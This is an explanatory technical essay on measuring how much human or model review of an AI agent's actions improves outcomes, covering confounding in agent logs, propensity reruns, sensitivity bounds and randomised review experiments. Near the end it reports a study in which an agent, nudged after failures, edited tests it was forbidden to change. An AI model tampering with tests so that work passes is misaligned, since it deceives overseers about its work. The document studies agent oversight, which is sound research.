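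The checks are much more convincing in a randomised trial, such as those behind Imai's examples and the student-aid study. In a trial, the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people in each group shows the true effect, apart from chance error. A poor ranking therefore scores poorly even if the forest that produced it was trained on confounded data. An operator could train a forest on the ordinary log, then test its ranking on a smaller set of cases randomly assigned to review or no review.

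## Whether the agent's own records can remove the confounding

A supervisor who takes over a chat may be reacting to something that no log contains, whereas an agent works from text that the operator can save. Similarly, Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, consider unconfoundedness defensible for automated recommendation and pricing systems whose algorithm the analyst controls, but think it may rarely hold when people made the decisions. An agent's log might therefore support estimates that a record of human decisions could not.

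The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whether the agent makes a request depends only on its context (all the text it has to work from at that moment), its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the random sampling by which a language model picks each word.
2. The log contains the context.
3. The random sampling is unrelated to how the case would turn out, with or without review.

If all of this is true and every request leads to review, then among cases with the same context, only chance decides which ones a person reviews. Review is then unconfounded given the log. Suppose two customers send exactly the same messages about a $300 charge, and one of them is lying. The lie affects whether a refund is correct, but the agent has the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to ask about either.

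Researchers already rely on this reasoning for simpler systems. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) treats algorithms' decisions as natural experiments because an algorithm can respond only to its inputs. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies classifiers that can decline to answer. Such a classifier does not see the correct label of a new input, so its decision to abstain can depend on the label only through the input. Agents are more complicated, and each premise can fail for them.

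### What the log leaves out

Factors other than the model can also determine whether a request reaches a person. An operator may put a filter between the agent and the review desk, such as one that drops requests about refunds under $50 or forces a review when a separate fraud score is high. The analyst then needs the filter's inputs too. The operator may also switch to a new version of the model partway through the period, so the log should record which version handled each case. And if staff choose which requests to answer, their unrecorded judgement can confound the comparison again.

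The saved text is often incomplete. A log may contain the chat with the customer but omit the operator's instructions, documents the agent retrieved, notes from earlier sessions, or reasoning that the model's provider does not disclose. If the system summarized a long chat to fit the model's context limit, the agent worked from the summary, while the log holds the original.

Even a complete log is hard to use. Long chats are almost never identical, so the analyst must reduce thousands of words to a manageable set of numbers to compare cases. If those numbers leave out the detail that made the agent ask, the analysis has the same gap as one based on a refund log that doesn't record the agent's doubt.

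### Estimating the propensity by rerunning the agent

An analyst who knows each case's propensity, meaning its probability of being reviewed given its context, can adjust for that one number instead of summarising the text, provided the other premises hold. This works because cases with the same propensity have, on average, the same mix of contexts whether or not a person reviewed them.

Nobody can measure this propensity directly for a human supervisor, but an operator can estimate it for an agent by rerunning the agent. The operator restores the state saved just before the decision point, lets the agent continue until it either asks for review or tries to act, and stops it before anything reaches the customer. If the agent asks in 7 of 20 reruns, its estimated propensity is 0.35. These reruns take fewer resources than running the unreviewed branch to its end in a copy of the environment,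 because they need no simulated customer.

In the refund example, suppose the agent's doubt comes entirely from the customer's text. Rerunning the agent enough times on each case would then recover its true propensity to ask for review. Using these propensities to weight the cases would give the correct average effect of review, even though the log doesn't record doubt.

Narita and Yata's method uses the same idea. It requires an algorithm that the analyst can simulate, so that the analyst can adjust for the simulated propensity instead of for every input. They applied it to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, where a formula based on hospital characteristics decided who was eligible. An ordinary regression suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. With the adjustment, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients,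 and Narita and Yata conclude that the funding had little or no effect.

The hospital formula always gives the same answer for the same hospital, so Narita and Yata vary the inputs slightly and record how often the answer changes. This works for a hospital's figures, but it's unclear what a slight change to a customer's complaint would be. A language model's output already varies at random, so the operator doesn't need to change the text.

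Their framework also allows for requests that do not lead to review. It treats the algorithm's output as a recommendation that people may ignore, and estimates the effect in cases where the recommendation changes what people do. This works only if the recommendation affects the outcome solely by changing what people do. An agent's request could break that condition, because a customer may give up while waiting for a reviewer who never comes.

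Twenty reruns give only a rough estimate of the propensity. For an estimate of 0.35, the margin of error is about 0.21, and 200 reruns would reduce it to about 0.07. Errors matter most when the propensity is near 0 or 1. If the agent asks about a doubtful refund 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of asking in all 20 reruns. The estimated propensity would then be 1, which gives an unreviewed case an infinite weight. The analyst can pool reruns of similar cases or add more reruns where the estimate is close to 0 or 1. All reruns must use the original model version and sampling settings, so an operator should do them before the provider withdraws the model.

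### When the same reasoning drives the request and the answer

Many agents write out reasoning before they act, and random sampling affects what they write. If that reasoning stays in context after the agent decides whether to ask for review, the same randomness can affect both the request and the outcome.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases with the same context. In half of them, its reasoning happens to identify a conflict between two dates in the customer's story.

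| Agent notices the conflict | Cases | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Success without review | Success with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| No | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The reviewed cases succeed 90% of the time and the others 44%, so review appears to add 46 percentage points. Its true average effect is 30 points, and only 14 among the cases the agent asks about. Reruns don't help, because they give a propensity of 0.5 for every case. The arrows in this diagram show what influences what:

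```
context ──► reasoning ──► request ──► review ──► outcome
   │            │                                  ▲  ▲
   │            └──────────────────────────────────┘  │
   └──────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The agent's context influences both whether it asks for review and the outcome of its work, so comparing cases with the same context removes that source of confounding. The agent's reasoning also influences both, but it varies between cases with the same context, so confounding from the reasoning remains.

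One remedy is to compare cases with the same reasoning, which gives the correct effects of 0.10 and 0.50 in the table. But real reasoning often ends with a sentence such as "I should check this with a person", after which the request is almost certain. If the agent asked in 99.8% of the 500 cases where it noticed the conflict, only one would remain unreviewed. Chance variation in the reasoning makes the agent ask in some reruns and not in others. Holding that variation fixed prevents it from confounding the estimate, but leaves little or no overlap between reviewed and unreviewed cases.

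A compromise is to save the agent's state after it has assessed the case but before it has decided whether to ask, and to rerun from there. Saving the state later removes more of the confounding but leaves less overlap.

The other remedy is to stop the agent's reasoning from affecting the outcome. Once the agent has decided whether to ask, the operator deletes its reasoning. In every case that goes without review, the agent starts again from the context with requests switched off. Success without review is then 60% in both groups, and the comparison gives the correct average of 30 points. If reviewers normally read the agent's reasoning, the operator has to withhold it from them too, or it will still affect the outcomes of reviewed cases.

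This changes the agent under study. In the cases the agent asks about, review adds 30 points if the agent forgets its reasoning but only 14 if it keeps it, because then it has often already noticed the conflict and can use that. An operator who tested the version that forgets and applied the result to the normal one would expect more than twice the real benefit from granting requests.

Sawarni and colleagues include an unobserved state of the agent in their causal diagram. This state does not confound their estimates, because they assign review at random and it cannot influence the assignment.

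### Agents that always make the same choice

An agent that always makes the same choice in the same context has no sampling noise to confound the estimate, but overlap fails completely because no context has both reviewed and unreviewed cases. This happens if the operator has the model always pick the most probable word, or if a program escalates every case whose risk score exceeds a cutoff. Palomba and colleagues show that with a fixed cutoff, an analyst can identify the effect only for cases at the cutoff, unless the model's own answers to the escalated cases are also available.

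Choe and colleagues faced the same problem in estimating how accurate a classifier would be if it could not abstain. In one of their simulations, two classifiers were right on 86% and 81% of the inputs they chose to answer, but would have been right on 86% and 74% of all inputs. An evaluator can estimate the missing accuracy if the classifier abstains at random and always has at least some minimum chance of answering, but not if it always abstains on certain inputs. Choe and colleagues estimate it with the part of the doubly robust score for the outcome without treatment.

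In tests on samples of 2,000 inputs, the doubly robust 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the two classifiers missed the true value 5% of the time, as they should, when the method used flexible machine-learned models. Intervals based on the same models' predictions alone missed it 64% to 91% of the time. With simple linear models, which could not capture how either abstention or accuracy varied, even the doubly robust intervals missed it every time.

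In another test on photographs, both classifiers used fixed cutoffs, and the interval still contained the true difference of zero. But the outcome model had to extrapolate from inputs the classifiers answered to inputs they refused, and the data cannot show when this extrapolation is reliable.

The result applies only partly to agents. In Choe and colleagues' setting, a classifier's answer is a fixed function of its input, so the random draw that decides whether it abstains cannot change the answer. But an agent may produce its request and its answer from the same reasoning, so the same randomness could affect both.

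Palomba and colleagues call random abstention impractical for systems that defer to people. Choe and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical uses, a policy may have to guarantee some chance of an answer. In the refund example, if the agent asked for review of 80% of doubtful refunds instead of 90%, this would double the number left unreviewed to 40 per 1,000 cases and add about six wrong decisions.

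### Proxies for doubt

A log that does not record the agent's doubt may still contain traces of it, such as hedged wording, repeated look-ups or the probabilities the model gave its own words. Adjusting for such a trace can leave much of the confounding in place, even when the trace is fairly accurate. Suppose a flag in the refund log marks whether the agent was doubtful or confident in each hard case, and is right 80% of the time. Comparing cases with the same flag raises the estimated effect for hard refunds from zero to only 0.04, when the true effect is 0.20. The estimate rises to 0.09 if the flag is right 90% of the time and to 0.14 if it is right 95% of the time.

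A pair of proxies called negative controls can remove more of the confounding, but under stronger assumptions. One proxy may be related to the request but must not affect the outcome, and the other may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by review. *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026) builds causal forests on this principle. For the refund agent, the pair might be hedged wording before the request and a mistake in an earlier step.

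The paper acknowledges that the data alone cannot confirm that a negative control is valid. Hedged wording, for example, would not be a valid control if customers who saw it argued back and this changed the result. Weak proxies can also make the estimates unreliable in samples of realistic size.

### How far a hidden factor could move the estimate

When a hidden factor may remain, an analyst can calculate how much it could change the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. A popular version is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds of review, where the odds are the propensity divided by one minus the propensity. Write e(x) for the propensity given the recorded features and e(x, u) for the propensity given the hidden factor as well. The model assumes that, for some number Λ of at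 least 1,

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on review and unconfoundedness holds. In the refund log without a column for doubt, hard refunds have a propensity of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. The odds are 3.5 times lower (0.43) when the agent is confident and six times higher (9) when it is doubtful, so Λ has to be at least 6.

A limit on the odds also limits how different the reviewed and unreviewed cases can be. Let μ be the success rate of the reviewed hard refunds. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, show that the unreviewed ones, if a person had reviewed them, would have had a success rate between

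max{1 − Λ(1 − μ), μ/Λ} and min{1 − (1 − μ)/Λ, Λμ}.

With μ = 0.65 and Λ = 6, this range is 0.108 to 0.942. The unreviewed hard refunds also succeed 65% of the time, so the same range applies to how the reviewed ones would have done without review. Combining the observed and missing outcomes gives these bounds for all hard refunds:

| Success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| With review | 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.108 = 0.433 | 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.942 = 0.767 |
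| Without review | 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.108 = 0.325 | 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.942 = 0.825 |

The lowest possible effect is 0.433 − 0.825 = −0.39 and the highest is 0.767 − 0.325 = +0.44. This range contains the true effect of +0.20, but it includes both negative and positive values, so we cannot tell from it whether review helps or harms. With no limit on the hidden factor, the range would be −0.47 to +0.53, so assuming Λ = 6 makes it only about a sixth narrower.

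These bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is compatible with both the log and the assumption. Dorn and Guo (2021) prove this for the average effect in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*. A longer log or a better estimator therefore cannot narrow the range. Recording better features can narrow it because, as Dorn and Guo point out, a hidden factor can distort the estimate less when the recorded features predict the outcome well. For easy refunds, which nearly always succeed, the same Λ gives bounds of −0.17 to +0.07.

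An operator can use *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) to estimate upper and lower bounds on the conditional effect for many kinds of case. The method works with any machine-learning model, including random forests.

### Choosing the limit

The right value of Λ can't be determined from the log. Oprescu and colleagues describe two ways to judge it. One is to find the value at which a decision would change and ask whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible. For a $400 refund, review has to add more than 2 percentage points to cover its cost. The estimated gain for hard refunds is zero, but the upper bound passes 2 points when Λ is only about 1.06, so the estimate gives almost no support for ending review of hard $400 refunds. For a $40 refund, where review must add 20 points, the decision could change once Λ reaches about 1.7.

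The other way is to leave out a recorded feature and see how large a Λ its absence would require. If the refund log did not record difficulty, Λ would have to be about 3.9. An analyst who assumed that no hidden factor mattered more than difficulty would set the limit on Λ too low, because accounting for the agent's doubt requires a Λ of 6.

A better check is to rerun the agent on a sample of hard refunds. This would show that the agent asks for review with probability 0.3 on some and 0.9 on others, which gives the correct Λ. But rerunning from the start of the reasoning would miss confounding that arises during it. If the reasoning fully determines whether the agent asks, no finite Λ is large enough.

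### Limits on averages instead of extremes

The marginal sensitivity model limits the most extreme case. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, show that limits on averages are enough to bound the bias. Their formula is

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S.

C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the hidden factor would explain. C_D² measures how much the factor would improve predictions of what gets reviewed. For the average effect, it is the proportional increase in the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) when the propensity e accounts for the factor. ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting the factor causes in the outcome predictions and those it causes in the weights. The analyst can calculate S from the log.

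For the hard refunds, doubt explains about 5% of the remaining variation in outcomes and raises the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) by 90%, from 4.17 to 7.94. S is 0.97, and the bias is at most 0.21 even with ρ at its maximum of 1, so the effect lies between −0.21 and +0.21. This range is half as wide as the marginal sensitivity model's and still contains the true effect of 0.20. But the calculation uses the column for doubt, which the analyst doesn't have, so in practice the analyst would have to guess both the 5% and the 90%.

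ρ is often below 1 in practice. Young and Dillon apply this kind of analysis to data from a product release, and note that a hidden factor with ρ = 0.1 would cause far less bias than the worst case.

Chernozhukov and colleagues use the formula to check the estimated effect of access to a 401(k) retirement plan on a household's assets. Employers that offer such plans often add money of their own, so assets may depend on unrecorded features of the employer. From the size of these contributions, they reason that such features might explain 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% of that in access. In one of their models, this could shift an estimate of about $9,000 by up to about $4,200. The lower limit on the effect is still about $2,500 after also allowing for random error. The unrecorded features would have to explain at least 5.4% of the remaining variation in both assets and access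 to bring that limit to zero.

An agent's doubt is a harder problem because it is often the main reason the agent asks for review. Chernozhukov and colleagues assume a value of 3% for the employer's features, while doubt about hard refunds has a value of 47.5% on the same scale.

### Rules that guard against the worst case

An operator has to choose a review rule even when the bounds are wide. Gao and Yin use the marginal sensitivity model to decide which cases should go to a person and which to an algorithm. They choose the rule with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as treating nobody, across all the sets of propensities the model allows.

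In one of their examples, each case has one of two hidden types, and people can partly tell which. People's decisions produce an average benefit of 1.2. In the records, an algorithm that treats everyone appears to produce 1.6, because people mostly treated the type that gains from treatment. Its true average benefit is 1.0. With the correct limit of 4 on the change in odds, the algorithm's worst case is also 1.0, so the method leaves the decisions to people.

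Gao and Yin also tested the method on loan and stroke data with simulated decision-makers. It worked best when the analyst set the limit correctly. When the limit was too high, the method was less effective but still did better than treating nobody.

Their data come from human decisions, and sending a case to a person preserves the benefit of whatever that person knows beyond the record. In the refund example, the agent has the unrecorded information, and its requests reflect it. Its 240 requests about hard refunds add 60 correct decisions, while 240 reviews of randomly chosen hard refunds would add 48. An operator who replaced the agent's requests with a rule based on difficulty could lose that advantage without seeing the loss in the log.

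The same caution can also prevent useful changes. With Λ at 6, the effect of review on the hard refunds that the agent now settles alone could be anywhere from −0.54 to +0.29. A worst-case rule that uses current practice as its baseline would therefore leave those refunds unreviewed, although reviewing them would lead to more correct decisions.

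## Randomising review at each step of an agent's run

An operator who controls the software around an agent can randomly select which steps go to review. If the software had sent a random half of the 1,000 refunds to a person, the reviewed and unreviewed halves would have contained about the same mix of easy, confident and doubtful cases. Apart from random error, comparing the two halves would have given the true average effect of +0.086. Comparing only the hard refunds would have given +0.20, even if the log didn't record doubt.

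Each refund counts as one decision, but an agent's run may contain a dozen decisions. Sawarni and colleagues therefore randomise review at every eligible decision point. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, their software pauses the call and saves the history of the run up to that point. It then chooses review or direct execution with equal probability. The agent continues from the result, and the software randomises again at the next proposal. Because the agent proposes each call before the software randomises, the random choice cannot affect the type of that call, so an analyst can study cancellations separately from address changes.

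Review at one step can change how many steps follow, or whether the agent ever proposes a cancellation. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the coin toss at each step is independent of everything before it, including earlier reviews.

### Micro-randomised trials of health apps

The design comes from research on phone apps that encourage healthy habits. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*, proposed the micro-randomised trial, in which an app randomises the same person hundreds or thousands of times. Their example, HeartSteps, suggests short bursts of activity and has five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 per person.

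*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) analyses the HeartSteps trial, which had 37 participants. A suggestion raised the number of steps participants took in the next 30 minutes by about 14% on average, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The estimated effect fell from about 66% on the first day to 16% midway through the trial, possibly because participants got used to the suggestions or tired of them.

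An operator usually cares about how a run ends rather than about the next half hour. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) adapts the method to outcomes measured at the end of a trial. In HeartSteps, early suggestions affected final habits more than later suggestions did. Early review could matter more in an agent's run too, for example by catching a mistaken customer identity before the agent acts on it.

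### How later reviews change the value of one review

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel two orders, so the run contains two cancellation calls. The table gives invented success rates for the whole run.

| First call | Second call | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | Not reviewed | 0.60 |
| Reviewed | Not reviewed | 0.80 |
| Not reviewed | Reviewed | 0.75 |
| Reviewed | Reviewed | 0.85 |

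Reviewing the first call adds 20 percentage points if nobody reviews the second, but only 10 if somebody does, perhaps because the second reviewer would have spotted the same misunderstanding. The effect of a review therefore has no single value until the analyst specifies what happens later. Sawarni and colleagues write it as

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h],

where H is the history up to the call and π is the rule for all later reviews. They use it to define three quantities.

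The effect of one review with later reviews random is the difference in outcome between reviewing the current call and not reviewing it, when a coin toss still decides each later review. For the first cancellation, it is the average of 20 and 10, or 15 points. For the second, it is 10 points, averaged over runs with and without a first review. The average over all cancellation calls is 12.5 points, which measures how much a review added under the experiment's conditions.

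The effect of one review with no later review is 20 points for the first cancellation and 10 for the second, an average of 15. This measure suits an operator who has one review left in a run and is deciding whether to use it now.

The policy gain is the difference in success rate between applying a review rule throughout the run and never reviewing. Reviewing every cancellation raises the success rate from 0.60 to 0.85, a gain of 25 percentage points. Adding the gains from reviewing each call alone would give 35 points, which is too high because the two reviews prevent some of the same failures. An operator choosing a permanent rule needs the policy gain.

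The effect of reviewing a call also depends on how often the experiment reviews later calls. If the software reviews later calls with probability p, the effect of reviewing the first cancellation is 20 − 10p points, which is 15 when p is 0.5 and 19 when p is 0.1. Qian and colleagues make the same point about health apps, where a suggestion may do little for someone who already gets four a day but more for someone who gets one every other day.

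Review can also remove later chances to review. In one of Qian's examples, treatment makes people less likely to be eligible for the next treatment, which reduces its effect on the final outcome. Suppose a review adds 10 points directly but makes a later decision point 40 percentage points less likely to occur. If the software would review that later point half the time, and each review there would add 5 points, the total effect is 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 9 points.

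### Known odds and the subtraction of later reviews

Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effect of review when later reviews are also random by averaging the doubly robust scores of the decision points in a group. Because the software set the propensity at 0.5, a poor outcome model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. This is valuable because the history of a run is hard to model. Qian and colleagues consider a correct outcome model virtually impossible even for HeartSteps, where the history at later decision points can include hundreds of variables, and a long customer chat is even harder to model.

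Estimating the effect with no later review takes more work, because most runs in the experiment have later reviews. An analyst could keep only the runs without any, but if ten decision points remain, just one run in 1,024 will qualify, which would leave about two of the 2,280 runs.

Sawarni and colleagues use g-estimation, which keeps every run and subtracts the estimated effect of its later reviews. In the example, the analyst starts with the second cancellation. Reviewing it adds 15 points if the first call was not reviewed and 5 if it was. Subtracting these amounts from the runs with a second review gives the following success rates.

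| First call | No second review | Second review, after subtraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 0.60 | 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reviewed | 0.80 | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

The difference is 0.20, the correct effect of reviewing the first call with no later review.

The policy gain uses a similar correction at every decision point in the run. With D = 1 for a review and π(H) = 1 where the rule calls for one, the expected outcome under the rule is the average over all runs of

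Y + Σ (π(H) − D) × b(H; π).

The sum adds the effect of a review at each step where the rule requires one but the coin flip didn't assign one, and subtracts it where the coin flip assigned a review that the rule doesn't require. The average success rate in the example experiment is 0.75. The correction lowers this to 0.60 for never reviewing and raises it to 0.85 for reviewing every cancellation, so the gain from reviewing cancellations is again 0.25.

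Both corrections assume that the model of review's effect is right, which randomisation doesn't guarantee. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the effect is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as the proposed tool and whether an earlier call failed. In the retail experiment they use 24 features and let the weights differ between four phases of the run. If a model of the two cancellations left out whether the first call had a review, the analyst would subtract 0.10 from every run with a second review. The estimated effect of the first review would then be 0.15 instead of 0.20, the same as without the correction.

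The linear model and the doubly robust method gave almost identical estimates of the effect when later reviews were random. This is reassuring about the linear model's estimates in that case, but Sawarni and colleagues point out that such agreement would not show that the model is right when the rule for later reviews changes.

Decision points in the same run also share an outcome. If a run with twelve tool calls ends well, that success counts towards twelve scores, and treating these as independent could make the confidence interval too narrow. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add up the deviations of each run's scores from the overall average, and calculate the standard error from how much these totals vary between runs. Randomising review separately at each step limits the information lost to the shared outcome, since a success raises the scores of reviewed steps and lowers those of unreviewed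 ones. But scores within a run will still rise and fall together if some runs benefit from review at every step and others at none.

### Results from simulated customers and phones

Sawarni and colleagues' main experiment used τ-bench Retail, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. They ran two agents, based on the small models GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, ten times on each of 228 tasks, for 2,280 runs per agent. The reviewer, a stronger model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer, but could not look anything up in the shop's database.

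With GPT-5 nano, the estimated effects of review were positive both for calls that read information and for calls that change it. The confidence intervals were above zero for cancelling an order and changing its items, but not for changing the payment. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all reading calls was close to zero, but reviewing the calls that fetch a customer's account details helped. An operator who looked only at the average might stop reviewing all reading calls, including those.

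The researchers also checked their estimates of policy gain against direct tests. They chose nine rules for GPT-5 nano, each requiring review of every call of one kind and no others, and ran the agent 456 times under each rule. Both methods estimated positive gains for all nine rules. The direct estimate fell inside the g-estimation interval for eight of them, and the two methods' intervals overlapped for all nine. The direct tests took 4,104 runs, while g-estimation reused the 2,280 runs from the first experiment.

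This is good evidence that the linear model was adequate for these rules, but it cannot rule out small errors, because a comparison of success rates between two sets of 456 runs can have a margin of error of up to about 6.5 percentage points. One of the rules was to review the agent's attempts to hand a customer over to a human, so a second opinion on an agent's request for help may be useful in itself.

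The second experiment used ToolSandbox, in which an agent operates a simulated phone. A program scores how closely the agent's actions match the task's requirements, with partial credit. Each agent made 3,096 runs. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing tool calls in the time and calculations group raised the score by 1.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6.

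The timestamp result is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. Sawarni and colleagues estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls and did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if review never had any effect, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. A conservative standard correction would widen the timestamp interval to about −2.7 to 16.5, which includes zero. The researchers also chose the structure of the ToolSandbox effect model after inspecting the data, and the intervals do not account for the uncertainty this adds. They recommend testing promising tools in a new randomised trial, with the comparison fixed in advance.

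The third experiment applied the method to a harmful intervention. After failed attempts at a programming task, the software randomly gave the agent either a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit tests it was forbidden to change. The harmful note raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 when the agent had only one attempt left. An operator could use such results to decide when an agent most needs watching.

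None of this measures human review. A person might know things that GPT-6 Luna didn't, but would also take longer, and a real customer might leave while waiting. The agents were small models running with little reasoning, on tests that stronger models may find easy, so review may have fewer errors to correct in a better agent's work. Sawarni and colleagues fitted no causal forest, so their results support doubly robust estimation with known odds but don't show whether a forest would find the right steps to review. The scores from their design would be suitable for training and testing a forest that estimates the effect of a review when later reviews are random.

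### Randomising after the agent asks

The agents in these experiments could hand a customer over to a person, but they could not ask the reviewer to check a step. The design can be extended to include such requests. At every eligible decision point, the agent proposes an action and either requests review or doesn't. The software saves the proposal and the agent's choice before randomly deciding whether review takes place. An analyst can then compare reviewed with unreviewed points, separately for those where the agent requested review and those where it didn't.

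For the refund agent, this would give the correct effects of review, +0.202 for the refunds it asks about and +0.036 for the rest. Among hard refunds, the effect would be 0.25 when the agent asks and 0.125 when it does not, so the operator would also learn that the agent's requests contain information beyond the refund's difficulty.

Randomising after the request also solves the problem of reasoning that influences both the request and the answer. In the earlier example of conflicting dates, the toss would come after the reasoning, so the analyst would get the correct effects of 14 points for cases with a request and 46 points for cases without one. The agent keeps its reasoning, and overlap doesn't depend on how consistently it asks.

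Health researchers distinguish between "push" support, which an app sends unprompted, and "pull" support, which people seek out. Qian and colleagues note that pull support works only if people recognise that they need it. Likewise, an agent's requests for review work only if the agent recognises that it needs help. Liao and colleagues suggest that in an app with a "panic button" for users who need help, the decision points could be the moments when someone presses it. Randomising help only at those moments would show its effect on people who press the button, but not on those who need help and don't press it.

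Some medical trials record which treatment each patient prefers, then assign treatment at random regardless. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* calls these fully randomised preference trials. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) reviews 17 of them. In the 11 that supplied data, the share of patients with a preference ranged from 16% to 85%. The main analysis pooled 1,594 patients with back, neck or shoulder problems. Patients who got the treatment they wanted did better than those with no preference, by 0.16 standard deviations, and patients who got the other treatment did no worse than those with no preference.

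Patients may do better simply because they are pleased with their treatment, and the review warns that disappointed ones may lose motivation. A language model could also react to a refusal, because a reply such as "request denied" enters the agent's context and may change its next action. The operator would then be comparing review with a refusal, not with letting the agent carry on. A neutral instruction to proceed, worded as in normal service, avoids this problem. Repeated refusals might also lead the agent to ask less often later in the run. The estimates would remain valid, but they would describe the requests the agent makes when it is often refused.

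A gentler design, the partially randomised preference trial, gives people with strong preferences what they want and randomises the others. Wasmann, Wijsman and colleagues (2019), in *Partially randomised patient preference trials as an alternative design*, describe it as a combination of a randomised trial and a preference cohort. According to *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022), it can attract people who would refuse randomisation, but its estimates apply only to those with mild preferences. The equivalent for an agent is to grant every request for review and randomise review only at steps where the agent doesn't ask. No customer loses a review that the agent requested, but the operator can't learn whether the requests are worth granting.

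Selective trials, a design from economics, are a compromise. Participants can say how much they want a treatment, and a stronger wish raises their chance of getting it without guaranteeing it. An operator could grant 80% of an agent's requests for review and review 10% of the other decision points. For 1,000 refunds, this would produce 310 reviews, and most requests would still reach a person. The analyst must use these two known probabilities to weight the scores, which gives the correct value of +0.086. A raw comparison of all reviewed and unreviewed refunds would give −0.09, because reviewed cases would still be harder on average.

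The experiment works even if the agent's requests for review don't reflect real doubt. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) makes a similar point about trials that ask subjects which treatment they prefer before randomising. Its main result doesn't require truthful answers, although they must be truthful to be interpreted as real preferences. An agent may ask out of habit or because of a phrase in its instructions, and the experiment still measures what review adds when that agent asks.

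### Steps that must always go to review

Some steps are too dangerous to randomise. HeartSteps never sends a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicate that its owner may be driving. Qian and colleagues explain that the trial therefore provides no evidence about suggestions to drivers, and that any rule based on it must keep the ban. A similar problem arises when an agent can delete accounts or make very large payments. If those calls always go to review, overlap fails because there are no unreviewed calls to compare them with, and the operator should not infer from the results that review is unnecessary there.

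The software should identify calls that require review using a rule fixed in advance and based only on information available before randomisation. It can still randomise review at every other step in the same run, but the estimates for those steps assume that the compulsory reviews stay in place. For example, reviewing a refund calculation may appear to add little because a billing administrator always checks the payment afterwards. If the operator removed that check, reviewing the calculation could become much more valuable.

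The operator could still experiment on dangerous steps by randomising between one reviewer and two, or between a quick check and a full reading of the chat, so that every call gets at least the required protection. This measures how much the additional review helps, but not how much review helps compared with none. Leaving dangerous calls unreviewed is acceptable in a simulation such as τ-bench Retail, where mistakes don't affect real customers, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

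### How many decision points the experiment needs

For a simple comparison, the number of independent decision points needed to detect an effect of size δ is about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (δ² × p × (1 − p)),

where σ² is the variance of the outcome and p is the probability of review. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If about 80% of runs succeed, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

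| Effect to detect | Chance of review | Decision points | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50% | about 2,000 | about 1,000 |
| 5 points | 10% | about 5,600 | about 560 |
| 2 points | 50% | about 12,500 | about 6,300 |

Giving each decision point a 50% chance of review minimises the number of decision points needed to detect an effect, but a lower chance requires fewer reviews. At $8 a review, detecting a 5-point effect costs about $8,000 with a 50% chance and $4,500 with a 10% chance. A low chance therefore suits an operator with thousands of runs a day and few reviewers. It is also closer to how most operators would use review later, which matters because the value of one review depends on how many others follow.

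It takes more data to find out where review helps than whether it helps. If each decision point has an even chance of review, detecting a 5-point difference between the effects in two equally large groups takes about 8,000 decision points, four times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size. A causal forest that searches among dozens of features would probably need even more. This is one reason the intervals for rarely used tools in ToolSandbox were so wide.

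A good outcome model reduces these numbers. If it explains 30% of the variation in outcomes, about 1,400 decision points are enough instead of 2,000. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) gives an example from a smoking cessation study, where adjusting for how much of the previous hour a participant spent stressed might remove a lot of the noise. For an agent, adjusting for the number of failed calls so far might do the same.

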